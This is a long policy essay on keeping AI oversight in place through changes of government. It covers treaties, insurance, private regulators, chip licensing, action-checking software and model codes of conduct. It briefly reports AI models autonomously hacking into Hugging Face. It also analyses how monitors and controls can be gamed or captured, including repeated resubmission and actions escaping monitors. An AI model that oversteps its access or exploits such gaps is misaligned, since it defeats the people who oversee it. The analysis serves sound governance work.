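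Drafters can make a treaty slower to leave. Countries that joined the Paris climate agreement could not give notice of withdrawal until it had been in force for three years, and then had to wait another year. The first American withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, more than three years after President Trump announced it and one day after he lost an election. President Biden rejoined within months. Trump began a second withdrawal in January 2025, which took only a year because the three-year period had long passed.

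Some obligations can continue after a country leaves a treaty. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after withdrawal. Italy left in 2016, and a British oil company still brought a claim against it the next year. An AI treaty could similarly require a country to accept inspectors for some years after it left. But this would be harder to enforce. An investor who wins a claim can ask courts in other countries to seize the losing government's property, while no court can put inspectors back into a data centre that a government has closed to them.

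Domestic law can make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No president has tested the law, and the Supreme Court might object to it, as it has to limits on the president's power to fire officials.

### Procedures that a successor can learn to exploit

Governments can also try to restrain their successors with detailed procedures that require officials to give reasons, keep records and put every decision through the same checks. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that this can backfire. The paper is about governments that use AI to make decisions, such as who receives a benefit or which company to investigate. This would include an AI regulator that used AI to review thousands of safety reports.

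Peterson's mathematical model has three stages:

1. Legislators and agencies set safeguards. They can limit how many versions of a decision officials may submit for review, separate the people who review decisions from those who carry them out, and give courts or other bodies the means to reverse decisions quickly.
2. Under pressure to save money and time, the government adopts AI-assisted procedures. It chooses how many decisions to handle this way and how far to standardise the checks. The more decisions it includes, the more it has to standardise, because it doesn't have enough staff to examine every doubtful case.
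3. A new government inherits the safeguards and the procedures. It may be democratic, or it may want to escape the limits on its power.

In the model, actions are clearly legal, clearly illegal or open to dispute, and the review passes or flags each one. A bad-faith successor can break the rules openly and hope to get away with it, or search the disputed actions for harmful ones that pass. Someone who wants to use a regulator against political opponents would normally have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. With an AI system, a few loyal people could keep rewriting the justification until it passed.

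Repeated attempts make the search dangerous. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing review and lasting long enough to do serious damage. If the successor can make five attempts at each of 20 kinds of decision, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. With fifty attempts at each, the chance rises to 63%.

For most of the results, Peterson uses a simpler formula, in which the chance of successful quiet abuse is 1 − e^−(a + bxs). Here x is the share of decisions that go through the system, s is how standardised the checks are, a is the risk that exists without the system, and b is how easily a successor can exploit the system. Doubling both x and s quadruples the system's part of the exponent, bxs. Better safeguards reduce a and b.

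Standardisation has a second effect, because it makes open abuse easier to detect. Peterson assumes that the early steps help most and later ones add less. These invented figures show how the total risk can fall and then rise:

| Standardisation | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Half | 10% | 22% | 30% |
| Full | 5% | 39% | 42% |

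In Peterson's model, the two parts of such reforms have opposite effects. Making decisions easier for outsiders to check always reduces the risk, while making the approval criteria more uniform increases it. For example, a log of every decision helps a judge find abuse, but a scoring sheet that every office uses shows an insider what to write. Peterson isn't arguing against keeping records. The problem is that governments usually introduce both parts together.

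According to the last result, a budget crisis may push a government to automate more than is safe, and a later democratic government may undo only part of that automation. Each step in undoing it costs money and disrupts services, so the government stops when the next step no longer seems worth it, which may be before the system is safe again.

The model's results rest on its assumptions, since it contains no data. The main one is that more uniform checks make it easier to find harmful actions that pass. Peterson concedes that clearer rules might also shrink the disputed area, and that if it shrank fast enough, full standardisation would be safe. The model also assumes that safeguards stay fixed while automation spreads, and that attempts in different parts of the government are independent. If agencies share software, a trick that works in one may work in all, and the real risk would be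 higher.

Researchers could test the idea after a change of government. If Peterson is right, disputed actions that pass review should become more common in agencies that automated widely and use the same criteria in many places. Until someone does this test, the argument is a good reason to restrict who can repeatedly resubmit a decision, but not to avoid written procedures.

### What later voters are owed

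Entrenchment works only by making it harder for later voters to get what they want. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and proposed that every law expire after nineteen years so that no generation would bind the next. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones do, and that people could not rely on anything if laws kept expiring.

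In *Slaughter*, Roberts makes a modern version of Jefferson's complaint. He argues that if the president controls the agencies, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them, and cites a 2001 article by Kagan, one of the dissenters, in support.

Lewis set out to explain why insulated agencies last, but also found a drawback. As these agencies accumulate, policy becomes steadier, yet presidents find it harder to do what voters elected them to do. Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways when he was a senator in the 1930s, because transport "should be no political football". As president, he found transport policy incoherent and came to support a single department under his own control.

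The best reply to the objection that AI rules bind later voters is that a government can also bind them by failing to act. If officials let a company publish the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model, no later government can undo the release. A rule against publishing such a model keeps the choice open, because a later majority can still allow it.

That reply justifies some rules better than others. A lasting duty to report dangerous test results barely limits later voters, who remain free to ignore the results. A permanent ban on AI above a certain ability limits them much more, because people might have to go without new medicines while they tried to gather the majority needed to lift it. Those who write a rule also decide which harms are serious enough to justify it, and their opponents can entrench rules too. For example, a Congress that wanted no AI regulation could try to entrench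 a ban on state AI laws.

A government therefore has a stronger case for entrenchment if both main parties support the rule, if the rule has a date for review, and if repealing it takes no larger majority than passing it did. American statutes meet the last condition because no Congress can stop a later one from repealing its laws. If a statute gave whistleblowers the right to go to court, a president acting alone could not remove that right, but voters who disliked it could still elect a Congress to repeal it.

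## Courts, insurers and private regulators as alternatives

A whistleblower who can go to court doesn't have to rely on a regulator to act. Several proposals extend this idea by leaving most oversight of AI to judges, insurers, private inspectors or the companies themselves.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026), a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues for relying on judges because most of the law needed for AI already exists. People can sue in tort (the law of wrongful injury) for harm caused by carelessness, in contract for a broken promise, and for fraud when a lie costs them money. These rules don't mention any technology, so new technology doesn't make them obsolete. Legislators who write special rules for an invention have to guess how it will develop, often with advice from the companies that dominate the market. Dickinson would still allow new laws, but wants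 them to be "rare, modest, and general".

Courts update general law one case at a time. In the nineteenth century, an American hurt by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller, because the manufacturer had no contract with the buyer. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, but in 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable for failing to inspect the wheel. Other states' courts gradually adopted the same rule without needing new legislation.

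Oversight by courts is hard to capture or abolish. A president can't dismiss state judges, and a company that persuades one judge still has to face the others. But legislators can exempt an industry from lawsuits. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. An AI company could lobby for a similar law.

Tort law has also been less steady than Dickinson's argument suggests. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) describes how American scholars and judges remade tort law in the mid-twentieth century to serve economic policy, partly by holding manufacturers liable even if they had been careful. By the 1980s, vaccine makers and day-care centres were struggling to get insurance, and many states then limited damages.

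### Harms that courts handle badly

Asbestos can take decades to cause disease. By the time American workers began winning major lawsuits in the 1970s, companies had been selling asbestos for most of a century. Johns-Manville, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,500 claims pending, and by 1995 the trust that took over its debts was paying victims ten cents on the dollar. If years of talking to chatbots harmed some children's development, the victims would similarly have to prove which product caused the harm, long after the companies had replaced that product.

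Courts also struggle when nobody can show a personal loss. The credit bureau TransUnion wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue in federal court, because TransUnion had not sent their files to any business and so the false label had not yet hurt them. A developer whose reckless experiment happens to cause no harm may still have endangered millions of people, none of whom has an injury to sue over. A judge can order a company to stop before it does harm, but only if someone with a stake in the matter learns of the danger and can prove it.

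OpenAI's models did injure someone identifiable when they hacked into Hugging Face. Duball reports that a class action accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, which long predates such models. The suit also relies on the state's 2025 AI safety law to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" because it is unclear which laws apply to its products. Courts may eventually decide which laws apply, but Ball points out that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, which leaves few rulings to guide later judges.

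### When the harm is bigger than the company

A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion develops a model that has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the firm can lose only the $10 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year.

Suppose a safety measure costing $300 million a year would halve the risk. It would be worth having because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the firm only $50 million, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof".

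Compulsory insurance could correct this. The law would forbid the firm to operate without cover, and the insurer would charge less if the firm adopted the measure. If the premium exactly equals the insurer's expected payout, the firm's choice looks like this:

| Harm that the firm and its insurer would pay for | Firm's expected yearly cost without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
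| $10 billion (no insurance) | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| $30 billion ($20 billion of it insured) | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| $100 billion ($90 billion of it insured) | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |

The measure pays for itself only if the firm and its insurer together have to cover at least $60 billion. A law that required too little insurance to reach that total would not change the firm's decision.

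*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to require insurance because a firm that lacks the assets to pay damages has no reason to insure against them. It cites evidence from environmental law that compulsory insurance can help. In one of the cited studies, the economist Judson Boomhower found that an insurance requirement for Texas oil and gas producers substantially improved small firms' environmental record. Much of their production moved to larger companies with better records.

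The leading AI developers are much richer than the firm in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic, each worth close to $1 trillion, might be able to pay for $100 billion of harm, although investors would probably pull out after such a disaster. Neither could pay for a pandemic. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. A rich developer could also limit what it has to pay by putting its riskiest project in a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company liable.

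Nuclear power has had compulsory insurance since 1957. American reactor owners must buy a fixed amount of cover, and if an accident costs more, they all contribute to a shared fund. The cover and the fund total roughly $16 billion, and the law caps the industry's liability at that amount. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for the most capable AI. Developers alone would be liable, up to a limit, even if nobody proved them careless. The rules would also apply to near misses, so insurers could start learning before a catastrophe happened.

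The nuclear scheme has lasted almost seventy years, which is good evidence that compulsory insurance can last. But a public commission also licenses and inspects every reactor, and Trout does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation. The cap recreates the problem in the example, because developers would have no financial reason to prevent harm above it.

Insurers are harder to capture than most inspectors because they lose money if they are too lenient. Their main difficulty is setting premiums. They know roughly how often houses burn down, but nobody has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. If an insurer can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it has to charge them the same premium, so developers can't lower their premiums by adding safety measures.

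The amount of insurance the law requires can also become outdated. The federal minimum for most American trucking companies was $750,000 in 2025, the same as in 1985, although prices had roughly tripled.

Private insurers may refuse to cover the largest AI risks at any price. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. But elected politicians find it hard to charge people the full price of a risk. Congress voted in 2012 to make federal flood insurance premiums reflect the risk of flooding, then undid much of the change in 2014 after homeowners protested.

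The same paper discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil that would make developers pay for disasters they narrowly avoid. Suppose a model does $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The court could order the developer to pay $100 million for the risk it took, on top of the $1 million. But the jury would have to estimate that probability, and experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of a hundred. Payment schemes also can't deal with human extinction because, as the paper concedes, even governments could not pay for that.

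### Private regulators that compete for customers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want private organisations to regulate AI companies under government supervision. They set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators to meet them. Every AI company would have to hire one, but could choose which. The private regulators would write the detailed rules, inspect their customers and penalise violations. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the targets.

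Ball's version is voluntary and rewards developers for taking part:

1. A legislature creates a commission, which licenses private bodies that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer can ask one of these bodies for a certificate. The body audits it once a year against safety and security standards that the body has published.
3. Victims can't sue a certified developer in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
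4. The private body can withdraw the certificate from a developer that breaks its standards, and the commission can withdraw the licence of a body that does its job negligently.

Ball defends this protection by comparing AI with the telephone. If a swindler defrauds people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. The protection wouldn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still be sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

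Private regulators would probably keep up with technology better than government agencies. They could replace an outdated test without years of public consultation, and pay for experts whom a legislature might refuse to fund. Ball also expects them to use AI to write tests and monitor developers. Because private regulators would certify whole companies, developers couldn't avoid oversight by training a capable model with less computing power.

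The arrangement is less convincing as a defence against capture, because developers would choose and pay the private regulators that inspect them. If one regulator spends three months examining a new model and another spends a week, developers racing to release their models will prefer the second, and the first will have to speed up or lose its income.

Ball answers that if the commission closed a regulator for negligence, all of that regulator's customers would lose their protection from lawsuits. Even a developer whose own models were safe would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. But if most leading developers used the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to close it, because doing so would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits.

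#### The lesson of the credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the sellers of bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised a few agencies, and financial regulations gave banks and funds reasons to hold bonds that those agencies rated highly. According to the official inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. It eventually downgraded 83% of those given that rating in 2006.

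The credit rating agencies' failure doesn't prove that private AI regulators would fail. The agencies also misjudged house prices, as did many people with no conflict of interest. A 2006 law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from regulating the substance of the agencies' ratings, whereas Hadfield and Clark want the government to judge private regulators by their results.

However, results are a poor guide to how well a regulator prevents rare disasters. Suppose a strict regulator holds the chance of an AI catastrophe to 0.1% a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 99% under the strict regulator and 90% under the lax one. A government that looked only at results could easily keep renewing the lax regulator's licence for a decade. The rating agencies had also looked reliable for years before the housing market collapsed.

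*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay private regulators. Paying them only for each violation they catch works badly. When companies behave well, the regulators earn nothing and stop looking, and the companies can then start breaking the rules. The paper recommends a steady payment that a regulator loses if the government discovers it missed a violation. But the government would then need its own experts to check the regulators' work, and the shortage of such experts was one of the reasons for using private regulators.

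An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories instead of letting those factories choose. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report illegal emissions as legal, and the factories polluted less. An AI law could adopt all three changes, though an assessment of an AI model is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading.

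#### What American states have adopted

No legislature appears to have adopted the full exchange of certification for protection from lawsuits. California came close with the first version of its bill SB 813, from March 2025, which would have given developers a defence against claims of injury or property damage if a state-approved private body had certified the model. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity makes companies less careful and leaves victims to bear the cost. Private bodies applying for approval would also have audited their own independence. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his framework.

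Legislators then weakened the protection. By May 2025, the bill would only have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and a victim could have tried to disprove this, according to California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 gives no immunity. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

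California's law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving private verifiers, but it doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. Verifiers may take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A companion law sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits that law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws and a software trade association opposed them.

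In July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law that requires the largest developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which advised on some of these laws, argues that auditors have reputations to protect. It cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the risk of collapse had not kept Andersen honest, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect auditors.

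Private regulators would also depend on whoever licenses them. In a federal version of Ball's scheme, the licensing commission would include officials such as the head of NIST and the White House science director, who already answer to the president. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the other commissioners too. A new administration could then favour different private regulators without changing the law.

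### A pact among competitors

Developers could also agree on safety measures without any law. The September 2026 accord commits six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, to internal controls and outside audits. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The Associated Press reported that he also suggested a committee of about ten people would oversee the accord. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

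The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the government task force that agreed on the dates with the companies.

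Outsiders will soon be able to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but they may never learn what the auditor found. The companies set their own standards and choose their own auditors, and a committee of each company's board reviews the results. Competitors might gain by exposing one another's failures, but they can't inspect one another's laboratories either.

An agreement to slow down would do more than the accord, but it might be illegal. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to co-operate to slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot users sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the leaders' statements amounted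 to an illegal agreement among competitors that would give subscribers less for their money.

The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and the fact that several executives praised the same essay may not be enough. If the companies did make an agreement, its purpose may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule by which American engineers refused to compete on price. The engineers said that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that antitrust law doesn't allow competitors to defend such a rule by arguing that competition itself is unsafe.

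The subscribers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that the work didn't need to wait for a waiver. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, customers could still sue, so companies that wanted secure protection for a joint slowdown would need Congress to pass a law.

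## Rules built into chips, software and AI models

Oversight by courts, insurers and private auditors depends on people who keep choosing to act. Some proposals would reduce that dependence by building rules into the technology. Heavy lorries in the European Union, for example, carry a device that stops the engine from driving them faster than 90 km/h. Unlike a speed limit, the device works even when drivers have no fear of the police, such as on an empty road at night.

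Legislators still chose the figure of 90, and inspectors have to check the devices. An AI equivalent could go in the chips that run a model, the software that carries out its actions, or the model itself, and each option would put different people in control.

### Chips that report where they are

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but customs officers can't follow a chip after it leaves the country. A location check would let officials or the manufacturer confirm where it is. In one version, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature, a code that only that chip can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,500 km away. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther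 away, because network traffic can also cause a delay.

The check identifies a chip and establishes the farthest away it could be, but it can't show what the chip is computing or for whom. A customer in another country may be using the chip over the internet, so the US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access.

A simple version, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is already in use. The tool verifies each chip's identity and location, and covers more than 100,000 chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that its records are used in Commerce Department audits. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the tool. It made the announcement a day before its chief executive was due to face Congress over reports that its best chips had reached China.

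A hundred thousand chips is a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold, and even for that hundred thousand the check would have to be very thorough. About 2,900 chips can reach the EU's threshold for a powerful model in 100 days, so losing track of 3% of the hundred thousand would leave enough chips to train such a model undetected.

Nvidia's requirement is company policy, which a later chief executive could drop. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would put a requirement into law, but its wording has become looser. An amendment text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification" before a chip could be exported. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), calls for a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone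 has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department would have a year to choose the mechanism.

Periodic inspections would satisfy that version. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should come at short notice, as they do in nuclear arms control. The department could also comply without changing the chips at all, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to make oversight last, because enforcement would then depend on officials continuing to send inspectors.

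The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor and former physicist, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia's own tool makes it hard to argue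 that basic tracking is impossible. It is less clear whether tracking would stop smuggling, and Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether its tool could.

### Licences that run out

An operating licence would go further than a location check, because the chip would work only while its owner had permission to use it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how this could work:

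1. The owner sends a regulator a list of its chips. The regulator can also ask where they are and what they are for.
2. If the regulator approves, it sends back a small file for each chip. The file identifies the chip, sets how many clock cycles (the basic steps of its operation) it may run, and has a number so that nobody can use the file twice.
3. The regulator signs the file with a secret key. The chip's firmware, its built-in software, contains a matching public key that can check the signature but can't create new licences.
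4. The chip counts its cycles. When it reaches the limit, it stops computing until the owner supplies another licence.

This would show that a regulator had approved the chip's continued use, but not whether the chip was training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather, because Petrie's design only switches chips on or off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an authority could grant or refuse renewals based on current risks and whether the owner was following safety rules. The authority would still need inspectors and reports to judge either.

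Chip licensing remains a proposal. Petrie roughly estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a working prototype in three months and deploy the system through a firmware update within a year, and that a more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years. The H100 chip appears to have the security features the design needs.

The legislation is even less advanced. In May 2025 Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The March version of the Chip Security Act would require only a way to detect illegal diversion. Foster now plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip.

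### When a 90-day licence expires

Suppose a law requires a company to renew each AI chip's licence every 90 days. Petrie's design would count 90 days of use, measured in clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would need a licence for about 1.3 × 10^16 cycles, which would last 180 calendar days if the chip stood idle half the time.

Petrie doesn't say who should issue the licences but argues against chip makers doing it, because they might approve too much to avoid bad publicity. A government agency is the obvious alternative, but the legislature could abolish it without naming a successor.

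If the chips stop by default, all 10,000 will shut down once they have used up their licences. Under a sunset clause, oversight ends unless legislators act, but here the computing ends instead. Opponents of oversight therefore can't win just by closing an office, because they must also act publicly to get the chips running again. This is the best argument that hardware could make oversight last.

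But chips that stop by default could also stop for reasons unrelated to AI. The American government shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. If renewals were spread evenly over the 90 days and officials issued none during the shutdown, nearly half the chips would have stopped. Some might have been running software for hospitals or banks. Legislators under pressure to restore service might create a new agency that approved everything, or order the manufacturer to remove the licence requirement.

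If the chips keep running by default, hospitals and banks avoid disruption, but abolishing the agency ends its control, just as it would without the technology. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests a compromise in which a chip with an expired licence could run at reduced capacity. At a tenth of normal speed, a 100-day training run would take 1,000 days, while some essential services could continue. The safest default probably depends on how the chips are used. Stopping makes sense for a cluster that only trains the most powerful models, because few people would be hurt if training paused.

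No default setting helps if the agency survives but its aims change. A director told to promote the domestic industry could approve every application automatically, and the chips would accept the licences because the signatures were genuine. A director could also refuse to renew the licences of a company that had criticised the president. Licensing would therefore make it harder for oversight to lapse, but it would make a changed mandate or a captured agency more dangerous, because the agency could stop a company's computers without first going to court.

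Several regulators could share the power to issue licences. Petrie suggests requiring more than one signature, mainly in case someone steals a regulator's key, but this could also limit political abuse. If any two of three bodies could approve a renewal, one captured body could neither grant a licence alone nor block it. If the legislature then abolished one body, each of the other two could veto a renewal. The arrangement would also do little good if one president could dismiss the heads of all three, since all three could then fail for the same reason.

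The chip maker would also have power, because its firmware determines which regulator's signature the chip accepts, and only the maker can issue an official update to change that. A government with authority over the maker could order such an update, so other countries that relied on licences for Nvidia chips would also be relying on the United States not to change the terms. The licences would cover only chips from makers that took part. For chips already in use, Petrie notes that governments would have to compel owners to install the update or give them a reason to.

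### Software that checks every action

Controls on chips can limit how much computing someone does, but they can't keep an AI agent out of a bank account. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) proposes a way to control what agents do. McCann, who works at the software company Mashin, observes that developers usually decide separately what an agent can do and what its safeguards cover. As a result, some of the agent's abilities have no safeguard, and some safeguards cover things it can't do.

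The proposed solution is to let an AI agent choose actions but have a separate program check them and carry them out. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has no direct access to the bank and can only fill in a request that gives the payee, the amount and the account to charge. The program checks the request against the company's rules, such as a list of approved suppliers and a limit of £1,000, and then makes the payment or refuses. Every other action, from sending an email to changing a file, goes through the same program.

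McCann argues that adding more filters to an ordinary agent can't give the same guarantee. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others don't. "Never breaks the company's rules" is such a property. But checking whether a payee is on a list is easy, whatever program produced the request.

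The theorem rules out a perfect test for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs or restrict what an agent may run. McCann accepts both points, and that several imperfect safeguards may be good enough for many uses. Such safeguards are less reassuring for agents that take many actions. If each action has an independent 1% chance of escaping a monitor, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions will escape it.

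McCann has computer-checked proofs that every action in the system goes through the boundary. A test action took about a quarter of a millisecond with or without the checks, so speed isn't an obstacle. But developers can't add this kind of boundary to an agent afterwards, so they would have to rebuild most existing agents. The boundary also controls actions and not words, so a chatbot could still give dangerous medical advice.

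The most important limit for oversight is that, in McCann's words, "a structurally governed system with a bad policy faithfully executes the bad policy." The payment program can confirm that a supplier is on the list, but not whether the invoice is fraudulent or whether the company should have approved that supplier. Someone has to turn a general aim, such as preventing fraud, into conditions that a program can check, so the difficult judgement is made when the rules are written rather than when the program acts.

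The company that runs the agent would normally write those rules, and it could raise the limit from £1,000 to £1 million in seconds. A regulator could require outside approval for such changes. McCann's system would at least leave evidence. It records each decision in a chain where every entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later alterations show. But outsiders can use those records only if they have a right to see them.

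### Models trained to obey

Developers could also train the model itself to follow rules. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break important laws, even when their users tell them to. Human helpers can refuse to take part in a crime, and law-following agents would preserve some of that check.

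An AI agent that follows the law gets its rules from legislatures and courts, which can revise them openly. This is a considerable advantage over rules that a company writes for itself. But the agent needs a way to keep up with new laws and rulings, and it has to know which country's law applies when laws conflict. Such an agent makes obedience to the law more dependable, but it doesn't make the law harder to change, so a legislature can still repeal a safety law.

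Companies are also writing their own codes. Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if they can only finish it by working around the rules. For example, an agent without permission to open a database would have to report that it couldn't finish its analysis. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they will follow it.

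Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the original version of this method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help anyone, including the company itself, seize power illegitimately.

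That last rule could matter if future managers wanted to misuse the model. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, expects to revise it, and carries out the training. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialised models don't fully fit it. So a company could leave its published code unchanged and still train a different model for a particular customer.

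Training is also less dependable than an enforced boundary. McCann points out that training makes forbidden behaviour unlikely but not impossible. If a model broke its code once in a million actions, and its users had it perform ten million actions a day, it would break the code about ten times a day.

In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) raises a more basic objection to such codes, that the company being judged is also the judge. Sawaf compares this to a football team refereeing its own match. A company's code can't replace outside oversight, but Sawaf goes too far in calling self-governance incoherent, since a rule can reduce harm even if the company wrote it. A model that reliably accepts shutdown would also be easier for an outside regulator to stop.

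Sawaf proposes a separate system, outside the company, that would monitor and judge the model as it runs and whose decisions outsiders could inspect. This could reveal a change in the model's behaviour even if its published code stayed the same. However, the developer would have to connect the system to its model and keep it connected. Few developers would do so permanently unless a law required it, and that law could be repealed like any other.

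### Who controls the controls

The main objection to all these proposals is that they don't remove the political question. They transfer it to whoever holds the keys, writes the code or replaces the hardware:

| Where the rule is | Who can change it | What the change takes | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | The licensing body; the chip maker; a government with power over either | A new policy on renewals, or a firmware update | Chip owners, if renewals stop or an update arrives; perhaps nobody, if approvals just become easier |
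| An action boundary | The company that runs the agent | An edit to the rules | Anyone with access to the records |
| A model's written code | The developer | A new text and more training | The public, if the developer publishes the text; few outsiders can check the training |

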